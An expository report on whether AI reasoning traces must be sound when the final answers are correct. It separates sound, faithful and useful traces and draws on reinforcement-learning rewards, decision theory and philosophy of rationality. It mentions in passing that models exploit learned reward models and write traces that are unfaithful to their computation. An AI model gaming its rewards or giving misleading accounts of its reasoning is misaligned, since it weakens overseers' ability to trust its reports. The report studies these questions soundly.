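# Whether an AI system's reasoning traces must be sound when its final answers are correct

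## Reasoning traces, correct answers and the properties that can come apart

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers usually have it write out some working before it answers a problem. This working is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought or intermediate tokens. The final answer is the part of the output that is marked right or wrong. A model can write steps that are false or unrelated to the problem and still reach the correct answer. Whether this matters depends on what the trace is for, and researchers disagree partly because they want to use traces for different purposes.

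A simple arithmetic problem illustrates most of the issues. A teacher has three boxes of four pens each and gives away two pens. How many pens are left? The answer is 10, because 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 − 2 = 10.

### How a model produces a trace and then an answer

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the question about the pens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. After dozens or thousands of these rounds, a marker ends the trace, and the same process then produces the answer. The trace affects the answer because it is part of the text from which the model computes the answer.

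*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of training its model R1, includes a trace in which an early version of the model stops partway through an algebra problem, writes "Wait, wait" and "aha moment", and starts the problem again. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to reading this as a sudden realisation in *Position*. People say "aha" when they have just changed their minds, but the model, they argue, has no such inner state to express, and its next round of computation differs from the previous one only in that the text is one token longer. They would like the field to stop using the term "reasoning trace". The term is now standard, though, and people can use it without accepting that the text is reasoning.

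They do accept that models perform better on many tasks when they write a trace first, but say that the reasons are less clear. One proposed reason is that the model's architecture fixes the depth of a single round of computation, so the model cannot take more steps within that round when the problem is harder. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace as a practical way round that limit, because the model can write down a partial result, such as the 12 pens, and build on it in later rounds.

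Training is where the content of the trace drops out of view. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes two training signals. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For a question x and an answer y,

R_out(x, y) = 1 if a verifier accepts y as correct, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier may be a program that compares y with a known solution, or one that runs submitted code against tests. A process reward scores the steps of the trace and adds up the scores:

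R_proc(x, z, y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where z is the trace and r_t is the score for step t, given the question and the steps so far. The trace z appears nowhere in the first formula.

DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero, the version of R1 that it trained by reinforcement learning alone, shows what follows from that. For each question the model writes 16 outputs. A rule-based program rewards an output for a correct answer, and also for placing trace and answer between the right tags. Each output i then receives an "advantage", which measures how it did against the rest of its group:

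A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

The training algorithm makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose that four of the 16 attempts at the pens problem end in 10, that a correct answer earns 1 point, and that every attempt has its tags in order. The four correct attempts each get an advantage of about 1.7, and the other twelve each get about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole output, including the trace. An attempt that goes through 12 − 2 = 10 and an attempt that reaches 10 through two mistakes both get about 1.7, so training makes the mistakes more probable along with the answer.

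Outcome rewards work very well for getting correct answers. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training. These rewards also put some pressure on the trace. Mistakes seldom cancel out, so if true steps lead to correct answers more often than false ones do, the reward will favour true steps over many problems, but only so far as they help. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that training of this kind encourages traces that help to produce correct answers, but does nothing to enforce that a trace is a valid derivation of its answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares the two kinds of reward in small models, states that outcome rewards often leave the chain of steps "underdetermined, brittle, or logically inconsistent".

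Process rewards are a possible remedy, but the textbook describes them as harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit. DeepSeek decided against learned reward models, whether outcome or process, for its reasoning tasks because it had observed that models find ways to exploit them in large-scale training. Two of the rewards used to train the final R1 did apply to the trace, but neither measured whether its steps were true. One measured the share of words in the intended language, because R1-Zero had tended to mix English and Chinese. The other was a safety score that covered both the trace and the answer.

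Most users never see a raw trace from the large American laboratories. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for this feature of its Claude models, says developers can instead get a summary written by a separate model, which current models hide unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, and Google's *Gemini thinking* also describe summaries on request and no access to the full text. Models with downloadable weights are the main exception. R1 provides its traces in full, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can return the raw traces of the company's open models.

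A summary has a different writer from the trace, so it may be sound where the trace was not. Someone condensing a muddled solution to the pens problem might well tidy it into 12 − 2 = 10. Summaries also replace traces outside programming interfaces. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and the company said that it had released the chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the document was a rewritten summary that two human experts had prepared with the help of another model. Some computation may also leave no text to summarise. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model does part of its reasoning in repeated internal passes, though Raschka, who writes about model architectures, points out that OpenAI has not confirmed this and that Astra still produces traces.

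### Sound, faithful and useful

Three properties of a reasoning trace are easy to confuse. A trace is *sound* if each step the answer depends on is true of the problem and follows from what precedes it. It is *faithful* if it reports what led the model to its answer. It is *useful* if its presence makes a correct answer more likely, whatever its content.

Each property requires different evidence. A reader can judge soundness from the problem and the trace alone. Faithfulness concerns the model's computation, which a reader cannot see, so researchers usually have to intervene. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step to see whether the answer changes in a predictable way, as it should if the model depends on that step. Researchers can measure usefulness by comparing how often the model is right with and without the trace.

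Many papers use "valid" to mean what "sound" means in this report. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. Soundness is the stronger property and the one that matters here.

Now take a weak model which, if it has to answer the pens problem with no trace, gets 10 four times in ten. It writes:

> Three boxes of four pens make 12 pens. 12 − 2 = 10.

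The trace is sound. It is also faithful if the model computes its answer from the 12 written in the trace, so that changing the 12 to 20 would change the answer to 18. If the model is nearly always right after writing the trace, the trace is useful too.

On another attempt the same model writes:

> Three boxes of four pens make 11 pens. The teacher gave away one pen. 11 − 1 = 10.

The first two sentences are false. The total and the number of pens given away are each one too low, so the errors cancel. The arithmetic in the last line is correct, but the figures it uses are wrong. The trace is unsound, but it can still be faithful if the model did get 10 from the 11 and the 1. It is also useful here, because a model with those lines in front of it will almost certainly answer 10, though the same mistakes might not cancel on another problem.

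Next, imagine a second model whose training data contained this very puzzle along with its solution. It would answer 10 whatever came before. It writes:

> Three boxes of four pens make 12 pens. 12 − 2 = 10.

This trace is identical to the first, so it is just as sound, and a reader could not tell the two apart. But the model did not use the 12 to produce its answer, and it would still answer 10 if someone changed the 12 to 20. The trace is therefore not faithful. It is also not useful, because the model would have been right without it.

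A trace can also consist of twenty dots. Such a trace contains no false statements, but it is not sound, because the answer doesn't follow from it, and it is not faithful, because it reports nothing. It may still be useful, since each dot adds a round of computation before the answer. A 2024 experiment described in Quanta Magazine found that strings of dots could replace a readable trace.

One more case completes the set. Suppose the second model had never met the puzzle but had picked up a crude association between certain numbers, and writes:

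> Puzzles with a 3, a 4 and a 2 in them come out at 10.

The association is false as a general rule and gives no information about pens. But if it produced the answer, the trace is faithful. Nwadike and colleagues note that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. The trace is not useful if the model would have answered 10 without writing it down.

| Trace | Sound | Faithful | Useful |
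|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − 2 = 10, and the model computes from the 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11 − 1 = 10, with two errors that cancel | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12 − 2 = 10, when the answer was certain beforehand | Yes | No | No |
| Twenty dots | No | No | Yes |
| A false rule of thumb that did produce the answer | No | Yes | No |

For any two of the three columns, every combination of yes and no appears in at least one row, so none of these properties guarantees or rules out another. The entries are stipulated for imagined models, and experiments are needed to find out which rows real models occupy and how often.

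In arithmetic and deduction, if the trace is sound and the model gives the answer that the trace reaches, then the answer is correct. But a correct answer does not imply a sound trace, as the 11 − 1 trace shows.

### Retracted steps and skipped steps

Anyone who wants to count unsound traces has to decide what to do with two very common features of them.

One is the false start, which is common in long traces. Anthropic describes the process as including approaches that the model tries and then abandons when they "do not hold up". Suppose a trace reads "3 × 4 = 14. Wait, 3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 2 = 10." The trace contains a false statement, but it is sound because the model withdraws the 14 before using it, so the answer does not depend on it. If a later line used the 14 despite the "Wait", the trace would be unsound. A trace that went from 14 to 12 without withdrawing the 14 would also be unsound,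 because the 12 would not follow from what precedes it.

Some published measures draw the line elsewhere. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* defines its process reward as the number of correct steps divided by the total number of steps. Taken literally, this definition gives the self-correcting trace a score of two thirds, so the trace loses credit for a mistake it later corrects.

The other feature is the skipped step. "Three boxes of four make 12, so 10 are left" omits the subtraction, but everything it states is true and any reader can supply the missing line from the problem, so the trace is incomplete but still counts as sound. A gap is an error when no true step would fill it, as in "3 + 4 = 7, so 10 are left." A trace that omits every step, like the row of dots, is more than incomplete, because there has to be at least one step for the answer to follow from.

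Puduppully and colleagues apply a stricter rule, and it is worth seeing why. They work with iGSM, a synthetic collection of school-arithmetic word problems in which every quantity has a name and a known list of the other quantities it depends on. This lets a program do the checking. The program verifies that:

- the trace defines every name before using it;
- each definition draws on exactly the right inputs;
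- the arithmetic is correct;
- the trace ends with the quantity the question asked about.

Under these rules, a trace would fail if it used the 12 without first deriving it, or if a step read the wrong quantity, even one with the same value as the right quantity. The program is more lenient than the definition above in that it does not check which operation combines two quantities. A trace that adds where it should multiply can pass and can lead to a wrong answer.

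These choices are sensible for a machine-checked experiment, since a program cannot easily judge which gaps a reader would fill. The team found that 31.6% of correct answers on its hardest problems had invalid traces, but that figure depends on these choices and would change somewhat under a different test.

### Four senses of "must"

If we distinguish these properties, the question of whether a trace must be sound becomes several questions. People interviewed by Quanta Magazine answered different ones. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, said it is more productive to talk about what the models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute granted that a system can be valuable even if nobody understands how it works, and gave the example of AlphaFold, Google's protein-structure program. She also said that "you want the right answer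 for the right reason", so that you can trust the system. These remarks are compatible because Bubeck is talking about getting results, while Mitchell's second remark is about when to depend on them.

There are four things that "must" can mean here, and each can have its own answer.

- *Needed to reach the answer.* This is a question of cause and effect, and the answer can be no however much soundness matters for other purposes, because cancelling errors or a row of dots may also bring a model to 10.
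- *Needed for the system to be rational.* Norms of good reasoning apply to the way a system forms its beliefs and choices as well as to how these turn out, so on some views a system could be right every time and still fall short of them.
- *Needed for others to rely on it.* This depends on what people can check and on what they will use, so a person who can count the pens may ignore the working, while a stock-keeping program that copies the 11 out of the trace will go wrong even though the final answer was correct.
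- *Needed for the answer to count as correct.* This depends on what the question asked for, since a bare number settles "how many pens are left?" but only a derivation settles "show that 10 pens are left".

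## Judging a system by its answers alone

If results are all that matter, there is a simple standard for an AI system: it should give the best available answers, however it arrives at them. This is behavioural optimality. An exact statement needs a set X of inputs, a probability p(x) that each input x comes up, and a utility U(x, y), which is a number for how good the answer y is when the input is x. A policy π gives the probability of each answer to each input. The value of the policy is

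V(π) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y π(y | x) U(x, y),

and a policy is behaviourally optimal over X if no other policy has a higher value. When U is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, V(π) is just the system's expected accuracy.

A model that writes a trace z before it answers has a policy too. Its probability of giving the answer y is

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) π(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all the traces it might write. The value depends only on this total, so one model can write sound traces and another unsound ones while the two have exactly the same value.

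Whether a program is behaviourally optimal depends on the choice of X. If X contains only the pens problem, a program that prints "10" for every input is behaviourally optimal. X could instead contain every puzzle of the same form with one to nine boxes, one to nine pens in each box, and a teacher who gives away anywhere from one pen to all of them. There are 2,025 such puzzles, and the answer is 10 in 56 of them. If all are equally likely, the same program scores 2.8%.

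### Choosing as if by calculation

Economists and decision theorists have long judged behaviour this way. The usual example is the economist Milton Friedman's expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he solves the equations for the balls' paths before each stroke. He only plays *as if* he did this calculation, but he would not be an expert if he could not get roughly the same results.

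Friedman was defending theories that predict behaviour. The statistician Leonard Savage worked on the norms of choice, and his theorem permits a similar reading. Savage considered a person choosing between acts whose consequences depend on the state of the world, so that act A has the consequence A(S) in state S. He laid down axioms for the person's preferences. One of them rules out cycles. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up holding what they started with, minus the money. Another requires that if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to happen, the preference between them should depend only on what follows if it does happen. Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there are probabilities P and utilities u such that the person prefers A to B exactly when

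Σ_i P(S_i) u(A(S_i)) > Σ_i P(S_i) u(B(S_i)).

The axioms place no condition on how the person made up their mind. *Decision Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, states that expected utility is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not a procedure itself, and that rational people "merely act as if" they maximise it.

Savage's theorem gives only limited support to judging by answers alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that the P and u in the theorem need not be the person's actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might match their psychology better, though it regards the expected-utility reading as the best explanation of such preferences. *Rejecting Representationalism*, by Meacham and Weisberg, goes further and argues that theorems of this kind can neither establish what beliefs and utilities are nor justify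 the rule of maximising expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many economists equate preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, while most philosophers take them to be judgments that explain choices. In any case, the theorem leaves procedure out because Savage stated his axioms for preferences, so someone who thinks there are also norms for procedures can accept all of it.

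### When computing has a cost

Savage's theorem also leaves out the time it takes to decide. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian include it in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They describe an agent by a function f from everything it has observed to its next action, and they give f a value V based on what happens in the world when the agent acts on it. They are interested first in what the agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". They then separate several standards that people tend to confuse.

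A *perfectly rational* agent has the best function of all:

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, **E**),

where **E** is the set of environments it may face, with a probability for each. No real machine meets this standard outside trivial environments, because the next observation usually arrives before the machine can work out the best action. A *calculatively rational* agent does eventually return what would have been the best choice when it began deliberating. A chess program of this type finds the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and would lose every game on the clock. One might try to have the agent choose the best computations to run before each decision, but that choice takes time as well. Russell and Subramanian therefore optimise over programs. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

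l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, **E**),

where L_M is the set of programs that the machine M can run. By definition, some program meets this standard.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the effect of time with three decision procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and yields an action worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the agent must act within 6 seconds, the best program runs only the second procedure, since the third would not finish. They prove that, in general, when the deadline is known, it is optimal to run the single best procedure that finishes in time.

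Producing a trace also takes time and money, so by this standard it is worthwhile only if it improves the answers enough. If a model with a limited number of tokens gets more problems right by making a plausible guess than by starting a derivation it can't finish, the bounded-optimal program guesses. Russell and Subramanian accept that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating".

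*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes rational behaviour from rational reasoning and reports that researchers mostly assess behaviour, which is easier to observe. It suggests that bounded optimality is arguably the best available framework, although hard to achieve, and describes it as more concerned with the process of deciding than with the output. This description is only partly right. Bounded optimality does rank programs, and a slow program ranks lower for being slow. But it ranks them by their effects, so a program that reaches good actions through false steps does not rank lower for those steps.

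### The argument and its defenders

These ideas suggest an argument that soundness does not matter in itself:

1. The value of a system lies in its outputs.
2. So two systems that give the same outputs on every input have the same value.
3. A system with unsound traces can give the same outputs as a system with sound ones.
4. So the soundness of its traces adds nothing to a system's value.

Bubeck's position, as Quanta Magazine reports it, is close to the first premise. He said OpenAI aims to build models that "solve problems that matter" and speed up scientific research. Mitchell's example of AlphaFold supports Bubeck's case. Biologists use its predictions although it offers no reasoning trace, and they can compare those predictions with structures measured in the laboratory. It would be strange to demand more of a language model merely because it produces text before its answer. An older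 precedent is the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s by brute-force search. The result stood although no grandmaster thinks that way.

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that where people need to trust a solution, the trust should come from verification by the user, a third party, or a program written to check that class of problem. How convincing the trace looks should play no part. One of their reasons is an experiment by their group in which participants could not check a model's answers. Participants who saw the trace, or a summary of it, trusted the answer more than those who saw the answer alone, whether or not it was correct. Another reason is that making traces readable can reduce accuracy. When DeepSeek retrained R1-Zero on curated English traces, they say, accuracy fell and nobody measured any gain in the validity of the steps. They would rather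 let developers optimise the trace for accuracy alone, even if it stops looking like language.

Many systems now run code, search the web or change files while they work. Kambhampati and colleagues make an exception for these commands, which they say must make sense to whatever receives them, because the commands affect the outside world and may be impossible to undo. If a model deletes the wrong file before reaching a correct answer, a score for final answers won't show the damage. So the first premise is plausible if "outputs" covers everything the system does that affects anyone, including any part of the trace that people or other programs use. Some environments also respond to the reasoning itself, which complicates this further. The premise is hard to fault for a hidden trace that nobody reads and that triggers nothing.

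### Inputs that nobody has tested

If value lies in outputs, systems that agree on every input are equally valuable, but people can almost never know that two systems agree on every input. A program could check all 2,025 pens puzzles, but people can only test a sample of the questions they might ask a general-purpose model.

Suppose a system answers 300 test problems and gets them all right. If its true error rate is e and the problems are independent draws from the same source, the chance of such a clean record is

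(1 − e)³⁰⁰.

A system with a 1% error rate would answer 300 out of 300 problems correctly about 4.9% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A higher error rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so 300 correct answers out of 300 let us say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, n correct answers without a mistake bound the error rate at roughly 3/n. A 1% bound is good enough for many purposes, but a service that answers a million questions a day at that error rate gives 10,000 wrong answers a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test problems without an error.

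The bound also applies only to problems of the same kind. Suppose that a tenth of the questions in actual use are of some new kind, with an unknown error rate e′. Even if the rate on familiar questions is 1%, the overall rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × e′,

which could be anything from 0.9% to 10.9%. Further tests on familiar questions would shrink the first term and leave the second where it was.

Two systems could both score perfectly on the pens puzzles, one by multiplying and subtracting and the other by memorising all 2,025 answers. No test drawn from the set can distinguish them, but only the first has much chance of solving a puzzle outside the set, such as one with twelve boxes. Many researchers who care about sound reasoning do so because a sound procedure should carry over to cases that nobody has tried.

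Nwadike and colleagues build their guide to evaluating models around this concern. They define reasoning as a search. The system starts from an input x and moves through states

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, s_k = f_k(s_{k−1}),

where the state reached so far determines which step f comes next, and the search stops at the first state that passes a test H(x, s_k) = 1. Both the steps and their number depend on the problem, so a harder problem can take longer. There are cheaper ways to be right. One is *memorisation*, the near-exact reproduction of text from training. A widely used multiple-choice test asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and a model needs only to recall the phrase "appeal to ignorance". Another is what they call *comprehension*, by which they mean learned associations between words. Asked where Sammy should go if he wants to be where the people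 are, a model can pick "populated areas" because the words belong together.

It is impossible to tell from a correct answer alone which of these produced it, and the same question can fall into different categories depending on the model's training. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school-mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still have to reason to answer a fourth question, while the second may need only something like muscle memory to answer its 10,001st. If the test questions themselves were in the training data, the test measures only memory.

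They conclude that evaluators should assess traces as well as answers, and should ask that traces be both faithful and valid (roughly, sound). Evaluators should check validity mechanically where possible, for example by recomputing the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying the system's commands. They consider rubric-based judgments weaker evidence. They grant that current traces are often unfaithful, but see this as a defect to measure and reduce rather than a reason to give up on traces.

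Others who spoke to Quanta Magazine share the worry but put less weight on traces. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. Mitchell's group found that reasoning models could do very well on visual puzzles designed to test abstraction while relying on surface-level shortcuts. She wants the right answer for the right reason on questions whose answers nobody can easily check, as well as in mathematics and code.

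### How much a sound trace adds to a good score

It is the procedure that carries over to new cases, and a trace is at most evidence about the procedure. A simple calculation shows how much the evidence might be worth. Suppose that before looking at any traces we think it equally likely that a system with a perfect score uses a general procedure or a shortcut. Suppose also that systems of the general sort write sound traces 95% of the time when they answer correctly, and shortcut systems 60% of the time. After ten sound traces in a row, if each is an independent piece of evidence, the odds in favour of a general procedure are

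(0.95 / 0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 99 to 1.

The scores alone would have left the odds even. On these assumptions, we learn something from checking ten traces that we couldn't learn from asking more questions from the same test, however many we asked.

But this result depends mostly on the 60% figure. Models learn from a vast number of correct worked solutions, so a system that relied on shortcuts might have learned to produce sound-looking steps along with its answers. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he suspects something like this. His working hypothesis is that models mostly retrieve and stitch together pieces of what they have seen, and have absorbed enough examples of reasoning steps to imitate them. If shortcut systems also write sound traces 95% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the ten traces provide no evidence either way. This is presumably why Nwadike and colleagues ask for faithfulness too.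 Experiments are needed to find out how often correct answers come with unsound steps, and what happens to both the answers and the steps on unfamiliar problems.

Someone who judges a system by its answers can reply that wider testing is one more direct way to get the same assurance. Nwadike and colleagues themselves cite work that replaced a fixed set of school-mathematics problems with many controlled variants, so that memorised answers were less help. Such testing examines the system's procedure through its outputs, whatever one thinks about traces, but it works only for the kinds of variation that testers think of.

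The other way is to check each answer as it arrives. If the checker accepts only correct answers, we can trust any answer it accepts, however the system found it. This is much stronger than a good test score because it doesn't depend on new problems resembling old ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works along these lines, using the proof-checking program Lean. Kambhampati and Mitchell both told Quanta Magazine that the best current systems succeed partly because ordinary software guides and verifies their outputs.

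A checker that sometimes errs gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose that it accepts every correct answer, and also a fraction b of the wrong ones. If the system is wrong at a rate e, the share of errors among accepted answers is

e·b / (1 − e + e·b).

If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers (b = 1%) and the system is wrong 30% of the time, about 0.4% of accepted answers are wrong. On harder problems, where the system is wrong 90% of the time, about 8% are. So with even a slightly imperfect checker, the error rate among accepted answers again depends on the kind of problem, though less strongly.

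Many questions have no checker. Multiplying 7 by 13 quickly confirms that they are factors of 91, but a medical prognosis or a policy judgment may have no quick test, and sometimes the only practical way to check a bare number is to work it out again. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that models are supposed to supply solutions that users don't already have and may be unable to verify. Their advice is good where verification is possible. Where it isn't, the advice is still a useful warning against being taken in by the trace, but the only ground it leaves for trusting the answer is the system's record. Whether a good record can justify trust by itself is partly a philosophical question.

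### A machine that looks everything up

So far, the reason for looking beyond a system's answers has been that we don't know how it would answer untested questions. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, removes that uncertainty by imagining a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour, whatever the other person types. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When the person types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, it finds a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence. It does nothing else. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

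The table would be very large. Take a single message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are

10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

such strings, which is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of them are gibberish, and Block used a smaller figure. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences then gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He also describes a more economical version that stores a tree, with one reply to each remark. If the person types 50 of the 100 sentences, that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ paths.

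Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. His target was the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might type. If this is a claim about the concept of intelligence, one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. Some philosophers disagree with Block. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, so there is no need to consider its inner processes. But even if Block is right, his conclusion is about intelligence, while the argument from outputs was about value, so someone who judges systems by their answers can accept it. Someone with access to a complete and correct table would have no practical reason to prefer a thinking machine that gave the same answers.

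The size of the table matters much more for real systems. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can hold separate entries for only a tiny fraction of the messages it might receive. It has to compress, using the same stored material to answer many different inputs. In the pens puzzles, raising the limit on boxes and on pens per box from 9 to 999 increases the table from 2,025 entries to about 250 billion, while the instruction "multiply, then subtract" stays the same length. Good performance on a large and varied set of problems is therefore real evidence against pure lookup. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon even described the task of intelligence as averting an exponential explosion of search. Block considers a definition of intelligence amended along these lines and replies that anyone who adopts it has conceded his point,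 since it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine.

However, compression does not guarantee a sound procedure. Block suggested that a feasible version of his machine might combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like those of the early program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. Such a mixture is a much more realistic worry than a complete table. A trick can also be very compact. For example, "Multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third" gives the right answer to all 250 billion pens puzzles. But if the teacher with three boxes of four pens gives away two *boxes*, four pens are left, and the trick still gives 10.

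This example is a problem for both sides. A system that used the trick could write a sound trace, such as "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10", for every one of the 250 billion puzzles. Someone who inspected every trace would be no more likely to notice the fault than someone who looked only at the answers. To find it, they would have to pose a puzzle about boxes or find out how the system decides which numbers to subtract.

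## What rationality asks beyond good results

Suppose a patient believes that her test will come back clear because she can't bear the alternative. Her doctor has told her that 95% of such tests are clear, but she ignored this. The test comes back clear. Her belief was correct and the evidence supported it, yet most people would say there was something irrational about it. They are applying a standard of normative rationality, which requires people to form beliefs and make choices according to the norms of good reasoning.

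### Coherence, reasons and procedures

Philosophers usually divide these norms into two groups. *Structural rationality* is about whether a person's attitudes fit together. *Substantive rationality* is about whether the attitudes respond properly to the person's reasons, which for beliefs mostly means the evidence. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) illustrate the difference with two brothers, Tom and Tim. Each believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom also believes that he himself can't fly, while Tim believes that he can. Tim is less rational by the substantive standard, because he defies the evidence twice and Tom only once. But he is more rational by the structural standard, because his beliefs are consistent and Tom's are not.

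The 11 − 1 trace for the pens puzzle resembles Tim. Its lines agree with each other but contradict the puzzle. A trace that put the total at 14 in one line and 12 in the next, without withdrawing the 14, would be more like Tom.

Substantive rationality depends on the reasons that the available evidence supports, so it doesn't require true beliefs. Fogal and Worsnip describe a customer who orders a gin and tonic, and a barman who serves a glass of petrol that looks and smells like one. It is rational for the customer to drink it. Drinking it would be irrational if the glass stood in a garage and smelled of petrol, however firmly the person believed it was gin.

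Not everyone accepts this division. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, report that some philosophers reserve the word "rationality" for coherence, while others try to explain coherence in terms of responding to reasons. They add that some norms seem to apply to processes and not to states of mind. In wishful thinking, the fault can lie in how the person got from the wish to the belief, even if nothing is wrong with the wish, the belief or the combination of the two. This is why the patient seems irrational even though her belief is coherent and the evidence supports it.

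The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used similar words for a different contrast. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he calls behaviour substantively rational if it is appropriate to achieving given goals under given conditions. His example is finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional limits. This problem has one right solution, and it doesn't matter how anyone finds it. "Substantive" in Simon's sense is close to behavioural optimality and has little to do with the philosophers' use of the word. He calls behaviour *procedurally rational* if it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

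This might seem to be the standard that an unsound trace fails, but Simon's test of a procedure is mainly how efficiently it finds good solutions. No person or computer could work out the best move in most chess positions, and he reports that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move. They rely on familiar patterns and stop when a move looks good enough. More deliberation can even make things worse. Psychologists asked people to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% X and 30% O. Most people looked for a pattern and guessed X about 70% of the time, which makes them right in

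0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of cases. Someone who said X every time would have been right in 70%. Simon's standard is therefore nearer to bounded optimality than to a demand for true steps, and a crude but efficient shortcut can meet it.

### What a Dutch book rules out

The best-known argument for coherence appeals to results. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. She will regard 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, because her expected gain is 0.6 × 1 − 0.60 = 0. For the same reason, she will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't rain. The two tickets cost her 1.20 and exactly one pays out, so she loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that these bets, called a Dutch book, together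 guarantee a loss even though each is fair by her own reckoning.

If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could instead buy the tickets from her. She would receive 0.80 and have to pay out 1. To avoid a sure loss in either case, her two credences must add up to 1.

Credences of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in no rain are as safe from a guaranteed loss as 0.6 and 0.4, even in a desert in the dry season. One person might get 0.6 from weather records, another from a horoscope and a third from hoping for rain, but they would all accept the same bets at the same prices, and no bookmaker could be sure of profiting from any of them. Like Savage's theorem, the argument restricts the pattern of someone's choices but not the procedure that produces them.

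It is also doubtful that the loss makes incoherent credences irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that many philosophers think the loss only reveals a fault that was already there. Hardly anyone will ever meet a bookmaker who knows all their credences and tries to exploit them, and it is unclear why such a remote danger should make a person irrational.

### Four meanings of "winning"

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more generally against basing rationality on results. They are responding to a view they often encounter among people interested in AI safety, that we should adopt whichever norms of rationality "win". They consider four things this might mean and argue that none gives us much guidance on what to believe or do.

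In one sense, rationality means avoiding *dominated strategies*, which are certain to leave you worse off than some alternative would. An example is accepting a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that avoiding such strategies requires only that your behaviour fit some set of probabilities and utilities, not that you calculate with those probabilities or believe them.

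Their example is an agent with *imprecise credences*, which are ranges instead of single numbers. To use invented figures, suppose her credence in rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and someone will offer her two tickets in turn, each for 0.45. One pays 1 if it rains and the other pays 1 if it doesn't. Her expected gain on either ticket ranges from −0.15 to +0.25, so her credences don't determine whether she should buy it. If she considers the tickets separately, she may turn down both, which would be a mistake because together they cost 0.90 and are certain to pay 1. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga uses sequences of bets like this to argue that rational credences must be precise.

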